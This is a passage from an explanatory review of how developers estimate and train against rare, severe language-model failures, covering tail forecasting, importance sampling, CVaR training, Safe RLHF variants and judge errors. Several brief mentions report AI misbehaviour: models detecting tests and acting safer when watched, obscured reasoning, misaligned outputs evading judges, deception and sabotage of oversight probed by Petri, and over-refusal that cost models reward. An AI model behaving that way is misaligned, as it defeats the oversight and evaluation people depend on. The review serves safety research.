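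Outside researchers cannot see private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to agents' tasks, which old chats rarely include.

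### Extrapolating from near misses

A test can be informative even if every reply is harmless, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this likelihood with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

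The more prompts a model receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them tends to be. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the most dangerous prompts, they find that this score follows a straight line:

score of the top 1 in n prompts ≈ a + b · ln n

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest test scores, then extends it to the number of prompts the deployed model will receive.

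Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds, for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The predicted exponent is −2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of about 1 in 460, and −1.78 for 100,000 prompts, about 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and read one reply to each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

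Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect a line like this, because it shows that the maxima of many distributions converge to one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues chose one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with other regularities in language models, so they had to test whether it fits.

A model wrote 100,000 requests for information about making or handling each of 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 requests, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some must have been very far off.

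The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time and usually by a larger margin. Typical prompts are evidently a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, and relying on them makes the risk look smaller than it is.

Small risks can also add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single request was likely to produce a harmful reply.

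The researchers also tested a case without malicious users. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a chatbot for a particular job. They measured how likely each prompt made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The model's multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

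The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts and only be more numerous. If the test contains no crises, the line cannot forecast failures in crises, and a developer would have to collect crisis conversations and extrapolate within those. The forecast also uses only ten points, so it depends partly on which prompts happened to be in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence because that takes little computation, but a real user could get the same information in many other words.

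### Oversampling and reweighting

Importance sampling makes rare cases common in a test and then reduces their weight in the result. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is a crisis, and an evaluator assembles a test in which 1 in 10 is. Each case gets a weight equal to its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test. The weight is 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 for a crisis and 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.11 for an ordinary conversation. The estimate is then:

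failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · hᵢ

Here n is the number of conversations in the test, wᵢ is the weight of conversation i, and hᵢ is 1 if the chatbot fails in it and 0 if not. Suppose the test has 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of them crises with a weight of 0.001 each, and the chatbot fails in 30 crises and nowhere else. The estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 3 in a million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one crisis, and 97% of the time it would contain no failures.

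The estimate is unreliable if the evaluator fails to recognise some crises. An unrecognised crisis stays among the ordinary conversations, where a failure has a weight of 1.11. One failure there would add 111 in a million to the estimate, 37 times as much as the other 30 failures combined. The evaluator also has to know how common crises are, which is difficult when most of a grader's alarms are false.

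Williams and colleagues suggest adding a correction of this kind to Deployment Simulation, so that it could reach rarer failures.

A harmful reply can be rare even when the prompt is ordinary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it replied to each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama-3.1-8B also looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on single replies, but less safe after thousands.

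Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a reply. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

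Angell and colleagues also had a model reword the requests without trying to trick anyone, and the rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 replies is too small to confirm a figure like 5 in a trillion, but direct sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies sooner. If the same is true of messages from users in crisis, testing one wording of a message will reveal little about its other wordings.

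This method requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

The rare event can also be an input that reliably makes a model misbehave. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use the term low probability estimation for the general problem of estimating how often a model will produce a certain output, given a source of random inputs, when the probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

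The study used models with one, two or four layers. Its targets were single tokens (words or parts of words) that a model would output for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. The models were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs, which gave the true rates. Each method had to estimate those rates from about 65,000 runs, in which random sampling would almost always find nothing.

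Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, a form of activation extrapolation, split each of the model's recorded internal activations into two parts and combined the first part from one input with the second part from another. If the parts are independent, 65,000 recordings provide about 4.3 billion plausible combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the recorded inputs did. Similarly, one could estimate how often a driver meets fog and ice together by multiplying the frequency of each, but the estimate would be too low if fog and ice tend to coincide.

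Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but activation extrapolation also beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when the search cannot find any input that triggers the output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that such failures were common and that the original scoring made them hard to see. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty was:

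p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A real evaluator would not have those probabilities, which the method is supposed to find. Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite at zero, and found that the unadjusted importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest outputs. Such a zero is weaker evidence than a random test that finds no failures, because the inputs were not a random sample and so the rule of three doesn't apply.

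Another proposed method approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, varies them, and repeats. If each stage keeps half, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 stages.

The best method depended on how bad each kind of error was. When underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad, the staged method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were much worse, recombining activations performed best because it tends to overestimate. A method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice for a failure that could kill someone. But these experiments concern one token from a very small model, and a dangerous conversation with a modern chatbot runs to thousands of tokens.

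### Challenge sets and automated search

A challenge set contains cases chosen because they are likely to cause failures, so a small set can reveal a dangerous fault that millions of random conversations might miss. It does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI still considers such tests better than Deployment Simulation for risks that are rare but severe.

A model's failure rate on a challenge set can be a poor forecast of its failure rate in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on OpenAI's challenge set.

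Prompt sets built from past failures are also biased. A prompt enters the set because some model failed on it, perhaps by bad luck, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. The set may also miss new faults, such as calculator hacking, because its prompts were chosen for the failures of earlier models.

Models can also often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would look safer than it is. OpenAI's challenge set should be less affected, because its prompts come from real users.

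Averaging the results of a challenge set can hide the failures it was built to find. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking of 11 models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage of oversight and other high-stakes misbehaviour. The rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or refusing too much, and be barely affected by grave failures.

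An algorithm can also search for hard cases. In a driving simulator, it might vary where a van is parked and when a child steps out from behind it, keep the variations in which the car comes closest to hitting the child, and vary those again. Jones and colleagues cite 2018 work by Uesato and colleagues as an early study of rare failures in driving. They also warn that a search can find failures too rare ever to happen in practice, or miss likely ones because it varies the wrong things. For example, a search that varied only parked vans and pedestrians would not have found Waymo's trouble with school buses.

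### Scores for the worst attempt

Evaluators can also score a test so that one bad attempt counts for more. Worst-at-k is the lowest score among k replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a chatbot's reply scores 0.9 in 95% of attempts and 0.2 in the rest. The mean score is 0.865, but 16 attempts include at least one bad reply 56% of the time, so worst-at-16 is about 0.51.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations scored on criteria from 262 physicians, uses this measure. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case. Models were also unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

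For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, the corresponding measure is pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k with a simulated customer-service test. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

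The average success rate does not determine pass^k. If an agent succeeds on every attempt at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its average is again 90%, but its pass^8 is also 90%. Pass^k falls below the average when an agent succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others, but it gives no extra weight to a failure that is certain to recur in one situation.

Neither measure solves the problem of rare states, because both are sensitive to unusual replies to a given prompt but then take an ordinary average over prompts. Failures in crises therefore barely lower either measure, just as they barely lower the mean.

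In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured inconsistency and harm separately. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Even the newest models often failed tasks they solved on other runs, and many were sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions.

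Their safety score takes account of severity. An AI judge looks for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund or a change made without permission, and gives the worst violation in each task a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (mean weight of the violations)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average.

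Rabanser and colleagues' safety score can also hide rare, severe failures. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with low-severity violations in 4%, because the scale counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and some are catastrophic, a range far wider than four to one. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the frequency and mean severity separately, which distinguishes the two agents.

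Rabanser and colleagues found few high-severity violations in their customer-service test, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. But the test was small, because they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors. They ran each task five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even with no violations in 130 runs, the true violation rate could plausibly be up to about 2%, or higher if runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

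### Failures that the grader does not recognise

All of these methods depend on a grader to decide what counts as a failure. If an AI judge detects only one in five failures of some kind, a replay of any size will give an estimate about five times too low. Checking the forecast after release does not expose the error, because OpenAI runs the same judge on the real conversations, so that figure would be too low by the same factor.

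The other methods also stop working if the judge never detects the failure. Every prompt then has a measured elicitation probability of zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In importance sampling, an undetected failure adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. An automated search moves towards the failures that its grader detects. Worst-at-k misses the failure too, because a harmful reply that the judge scores highly will not be the lowest-scoring of the k.

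The graders in these studies had clear limitations. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained a certain keyword, so they could miss useful answers and count useless ones. OpenAI's judge labelled only the final reply in each conversation, and it also read the model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour such as hiding uncertainty. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning, errors in the forecasts for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful replies that no judge detects.

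Sheahan and Carroll repeated their ranking of models with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got almost the same order. This agreement makes random error less of a concern, but changing the judge is only a partial check here because both judges come from the same company and may miss the same things.

Evaluators can measure what a judge misses by giving it conversations that experts have already marked as failures. This works only for failures that experts can recognise and agree on, and the three psychiatrists often disagreed about replies to suicidal users.

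## Can a system be trained on its worst outcomes instead of its average?

Developers can train a system to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of average reward. CVaR is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose a risky system has ten equally likely outcomes, nine worth 1 and one worth −5, while a steady system always gets 0.3. The risky system has the higher average, 0.4, but the steady system has the higher CVaR, because it averages 0.3 in the worst tenth of outcomes and the risky system averages −5.

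Researchers call this fraction the risk level, written α. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, CVaR depends on fewer and worse outcomes. In this example, the steady system has the better CVaR at any α below about 0.86.

CVaR protects people in rare states only if α is small enough. Chatbots A and B from the invented example mishandle 10% and 90% of crises, and B does slightly better in ordinary conversations. Suppose each ordinary failure counts as a loss of 1 and each crisis failure as a loss of 10. B then has a lower average loss than A, both overall (0.099 compared with 0.101) and in the worst 10% of conversations (0.99 compared with 1.01), because ordinary failures fill almost all of that tail. A comes out ahead only when α is much smaller. In the worst 0.1% of conversations, A's average loss is 1.9 and B's is 9.1. The losses also have to reflect severity. If judges recorded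 only pass or fail, A would not come out ahead at any α.

### How training uses the tail

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is the solution to a maximisation problem:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)₊] / α }

Here Z is the outcome, E is the average over outcomes, and (b − Z)₊ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b increases both the first term and the shortfall. The two effects balance when a share α of outcomes lies below b, so the best b is the edge of the tail.

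For the risky system at α = 0.2, the formula gives −2.5 when b = 0, −2 when b = 1 and −6 when b = 2. The maximum is −2, which is the mean of the two worst outcomes, −5 and 1. Developers can estimate the formula from random samples because it contains only an ordinary average. They can then adjust b and the system together by gradient ascent.

A more direct method is common in reinforcement learning. As Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, the system attempts a task N times, and training keeps only the αN attempts (episodes) with the lowest total reward. The update is:

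gradient ≈ (1/αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − q) · ∇ ln π(actions in episode i)

The sum covers the episodes in the tail. Rᵢ is the total reward of episode i, q is the reward at the edge of the tail, and ∇ ln π is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in these episodes less likely, and it weights worse episodes more heavily.

Training only on the worst outcomes wastes most of the data. At α = 1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes gives ten informative samples, and a developer would need 100,000 episodes to get 1,000 of them.

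The method also tends to ignore successful strategies, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. In their example maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one for each step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route gives the highest average reward, but the long one gives the highest CVaR. With α = 5%, the agent never learns the long route under the standard method. When the agent happens to take it and succeeds, the episode isn't among the worst 5%, so training discards it.

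Learning can even stop. If more than a share α of episodes tie for the lowest reward, then Rᵢ − q is zero throughout the tail and so is the update. Greenberg and colleagues prove that with batches of 400 episodes, α = 5% and a quarter of episodes tied at the bottom, the chance that learning resumes within a million training steps is below one in ten million. A chatbot whose judge only passes or fails conversations could get stuck the same way. If the judge fails 10% of conversations and α is 5%, every conversation in the tail has the same score.

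Greenberg and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to start training at α = 1, so the system learns what success looks like, and then gradually shrink α. The second is to make dangerous conditions more common in training, for instance by posting the guard more often, and correct for this with importance weights. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the update by a factor of at least 1/α, which makes up for the wasted data. In a maze, a driving simulator and a server-allocation task, the combined method achieved both a higher CVaR and a higher average than standard CVaR training. In one driving example, ordinary training led to a crash, standard CVaR training stayed needlessly far from the car in front, and the combined method kept a moderate, safe distance.

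The oversampling works only if the trainer can control the conditions. For a chatbot, that means having a supply of realistic crisis conversations.

### Limits on average harm

Much of the work on language models starts from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which limits average harm and doesn't treat the worst outcomes separately. *Safe RLHF* scores helpfulness and harm separately so that a reply's usefulness can't make up for its harm. Crowdworkers compare replies on each quality, and they label a reply safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model is trained on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. A cost above zero means that a reply is unsafe.

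Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a limit on every reply: maximise helpfulness while no reply to any prompt has a cost above zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replace it with a limit on average cost. Training then solves:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of { −(average reward) + λ · (average cost + d) }

The number d sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such judgments, reports that the method lowered the costs a cost model assigned to a 7-billion-parameter model's replies to prompts designed to provoke harm.

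A limit on the average safety cost lets safe replies compensate for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit even though the second reply is unsafe. In an experiment, they started with a model that answered nearly half of the prompts unsafely even though its average cost was already under the limit. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

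Their own method, RePO, sets negative costs to zero before averaging, so the penalty for the two replies is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. A later method, in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), instead averages the costs first and penalises only the excess over the limit. With a limit of zero, it would give the same replies no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average and not for each reply.

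In a test with the Alpaca-7B model, the cost model used in training rated 96% of replies safe after RePO, 91% after Safe RLHF and 44% before either. GPT-4, judging replies to a largely different set of prompts, rated 72%, 51% and 24% safe, respectively.

RePO removes the compensation, but its penalty is still an average over prompts. If a kind of crisis makes up 0.1% of prompts and every reply to it has a cost of 5, it adds only 0.005 to the penalty. In theory, the multiplier on the penalty grows until no violations remain, even rare ones. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap it because it would otherwise grow too fast to control.

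### High confidence in an average

A statistical guarantee covers only the quantity it is about, which may not include rare disasters. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present HC-RLHF, which adds a final test to Safe RLHF. They first train a model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which applies the cost limit to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then use held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. With a tolerance of 10%, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost violates the limit.

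A violation here means an average cost above the limit. Suppose the final test contains 4,000 conversations, four of which are crises. The chatbot gives a harmful reply with a cost of 100 in every crisis and a safe reply with a cost of −1 in every other conversation. The average cost is −0.90 and the 90% upper bound is −0.83, so the chatbot passes a limit of zero despite failing in every crisis.

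HC-RLHF's guarantee for averages held in testing. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, that result would rule out failure rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the 10% the method allows. But the trials used resampled data, so they were not fully independent. In another test, with one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest.

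The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mixture of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common.

Limits on average cost are still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies one without retraining the model. The method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, chooses the multiple on a small set of prompts, and uses the result to select among candidate replies. This makes a safety limit easier to change, but it doesn't give rare prompts more weight.

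### Worst replies or worst prompts?

Methods that train on a tail of outcomes differ in what they draw the tail from. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) sample a batch of prompts, generate a reply to each, and keep the prompt-reply pairs with the lowest reward. The tail is drawn from prompts and replies together, so dangerous prompts can fill the tail, as a developer worried about rare states would want. The method starts with whole batches and gradually keeps smaller fractions, a schedule adapted from Greenberg and colleagues.

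The tests used small models, mainly GPT-2. In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the risk-averse model averaged −0.44 on a sentiment scale, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 before training. Risk-averse training also beat ordinary RLHF in two tasks that rewarded non-toxic text, by smaller margins. However, the final risk levels in the comparison of settings were between 20% and 40%. Crises that occur in 0.1% of episodes can make up at most 0.5% of the worst 20%, so most of the training would still concern more common failures.

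Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of costs. Their method, RAD, is based on stochastic dominance. One distribution of costs dominates another, in the sense useful for safety, if it is no higher at any percentile: its median is no higher, its 99th percentile is no higher, and so on. RAD adds up the improvements over the original model:

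improvement = ∫ w(u) · (Q_old(u) − Q_new(u))₊ du

Q(u) is the cost at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1, and w(u) is the weight on that percentile. Training requires the improvement to reach a set amount. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while weighting only the highest costs corresponds to CVaR. The distribution combines costs across prompts and replies, so there is no separate average over prompts.

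But the formula adds up improvements without subtracting deterioration. Suppose costs fall by 20 across 99% of the distribution and rise by 500 in the worst 1%. With equal weights, the formula gives an improvement of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well over the 10 the researchers required, even though the worst outcomes are far worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such deterioration disappears, and report that it typically approaches zero by the end of training. Putting the weight on the tail also reduces the problem, because improvements elsewhere no longer count.

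In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, RAD's own cost model judged 97% of replies safe with the CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 55% with the original model. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, as its objective would suggest. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, with the rest tied. This difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

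*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that accepts α as an input, so a hospital could choose a lower risk level than a writing service without training another model. The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a small network that predicts the edge of the tail for each prompt. Its objective takes the worst replies to each prompt and averages the results over prompts.

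Averaging the worst-tenth scores across prompts can again hide failures in rare states. Suppose that crises make up 0.1% of prompts, and a chatbot always gives a harmful reply with a reward of −100 in a crisis and a reply with a reward of 1 otherwise. The worst tenth of its replies averages −100 for a crisis prompt and 1 for any other, so the objective is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899, the same as the ordinary average reward. The worst 0.1% of all replies together would instead average −100.

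Training on the worst replies to each request is better suited to the failures that Angell and colleagues measured, where a model usually answers a request safely but occasionally does not. Liu and colleagues describe the objective of Chaudhary and colleagues in the same way, but Chaudhary and colleagues' older algorithm selects the worst episodes from a whole batch.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters at five risk levels (α) from 10% to 90% and tested it at four levels in between. On a safety task, its worst 20% of replies averaged 8.54, almost the same as a model trained specifically for that level (8.58). A model trained for the worst 90% averaged only 5.57. The choice of α therefore matters, but a crisis is much rarer than even the 10% level.

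A CVaR objective can multiply the weight of an outcome by at most 1/α. The table applies this to a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the data. The 1% risk level for RAD is an illustration.

| Method | What training limits or improves | Largest weight on the rare prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF | Average cost | 0.1% |
| RePO | Average cost of unsafe replies, with safe ones counted as zero | 0.1% |
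| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Worst replies to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.1% |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 20% | Worst episodes in a batch | 0.5% |
| RAD with CVaR weights, α = 1% | Highest costs over all prompts and replies | 10% |

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) can put all the weight on a rare kind of prompt. Developers divide the training data into groups, such as crisis and ordinary conversations, and minimise the highest average loss in any group:

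min over models of { max over groups g of (average loss in g) }

A group's size doesn't affect this objective. A typical algorithm gives each group a weight and repeatedly multiplies it by e^(η × the group's loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Weight shifts towards the group with the highest loss.

The toy reward model from earlier shows that worst-group training works best when the model has the capacity to treat the groups differently. The model's only adjustable number is a bonus for doing what the user asks. Judges prefer the compliant reply in 80% of ordinary comparisons but only 10% of crises. Ordinary training leaves a loss of 0.50 on ordinary comparisons and 1.47 on crises. Group DRO brings both losses to 0.69 by setting the bonus to zero, but the model then predicts 50% every time and can't tell which reply judges prefer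 in either group. If the model can instead recognise a crisis and apply a different bonus there, the losses can fall to 0.50 on ordinary comparisons and 0.33 on crises.

This approach also requires someone to name the groups in advance and label the data. A developer of driverless cars who divided journeys by weather and time of day would have given no extra weight to stopped school buses. If labellers mistake indirect signs of suicidal intent for ordinary conversation, those conversations get no extra weight either.

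A small group also causes statistical problems. A large model could memorise 50 crisis comparisons, bringing the group's training loss close to zero. Group DRO would then shift weight to other groups, even if the model still did badly in new crises. Or the loss could stay high because the judges disagree. The three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies concerning ADHD, and no reward model can predict two contradictory preferences for the same pair of replies. Group DRO would then keep adding weight to a group whose loss training can't reduce.

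### When the worst outcomes are the judge's mistakes

All the language-model methods described here rely on a learned reward or cost. Where the feedback is wrong, these methods can misidentify the worst outcomes. The same errors affect average reward, but selecting only the worst-scoring outcomes can amplify them.

Suppose all replies are equally good and their scores differ only because of bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise cancels out in the average, but the worst 1% of scores average −2.67 only because of bad luck. Heavy-tailed errors would distort the worst 1% even more.

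False alarms can also make up most of the tail, since they can far outnumber correct alarms when real harm is rare. Training would then mostly push the chatbot away from harmless replies.

Pandit and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the reply said it takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this reply unsafe, along with one that refused to help someone get sensitive information from government databases. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts more to words such as "dangerous" than to meaning. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

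Pandit and colleagues also blame the use of comparisons. When two replies are both harmless, a judge still has to rank one as more harmful, and training raises that reply's harm score. The separate safety labels should prevent this, but k replies give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels. In an example they construct, five replies give ten comparisons, which outweigh the five labels, and a safe reply gets an unsafe score.

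Sensitivity to keywords could be particularly harmful in a crisis. In the VERA-MH study, chatbots' most frequent serious fault was failing to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. A cost model that reacts to the word "suicide" might put the replies that do ask into the tail and give a good score to a cheerful reply that changes the subject. A harmful reply that gets a good score from the judge may stay out of the tail, whatever the value of α.

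One answer is to improve the cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs on direct labels of safe or unsafe, and it agreed with people's judgments about 92% of the time. That is an improvement, but an error rate of about 8% is still 80 times the share of crises in the invented example. The labels also mark as unsafe any information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent, so training on them could teach a chatbot to refuse legitimate questions.

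Another answer is to check the results with a judge that wasn't used in training. RePO's lead over Safe RLHF was about 5 percentage points when scored by the training cost model but 21 points when scored by GPT-4, so RePO probably did more than exploit the cost model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also used a separate AI judge, and their model did about as well as models trained for each risk level. But AI judges can share errors, and Liu and colleagues say human evaluation is still needed.

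### The cost in helpfulness

Safer training doesn't always make a model less helpful on average. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, RePO raised the average helpfulness scores of the two models tested by 1.0 and 0.2 points, while Safe RLHF lowered them by 0.7 and 1.2. GPT-4 also judged HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF in 55% of 100 comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. But focusing on the tail can still reduce helpfulness. RAD's CVaR version won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF, and Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be worthwhile in medicine or law.

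The score that defines the tail can also reward poor answers. Chaudhary and colleagues gave their model the start of a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and stopped as it turned to the acting. The model added that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer loved it. This earned a good sentiment score but contradicted the start of the review. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed piece of human writing, rose only from 44.3 after ordinary RLHF to 47.4, so it gave little sign of this fault.

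The easiest way for a chatbot to improve the tail may be to refuse whenever a prompt looks dangerous. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe while being unhelpful. Refusing may be right when someone asks for help with a crime, but if the cost model also rates a refusal to talk to a suicidal user as safe, the measured tail will improve while that user gets no help.

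## Where should limited oversight be spent?

Methods that train on the worst outcomes need judges who can recognise those outcomes, and expert judges are scarce. The open questions listed in the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) include when to call in a person and which cases to prioritise.

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations involve a crisis, and the chatbot fails in 30% of those and 1% of the rest. If the developer can pay for 10,000 expert reviews, a random sample would include about ten crises, too few to tell a failure rate of 30% from one of 10%.

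### A rule for dividing reviews

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out a better division for surveys in 1934. The developer sorts the cases into groups, reviews a random sample from each, and adds up the groups' failure rates, each multiplied by the group's share of all cases. If the groups are large, the variance of this estimate is:

variance = Σ (p · s)² / n

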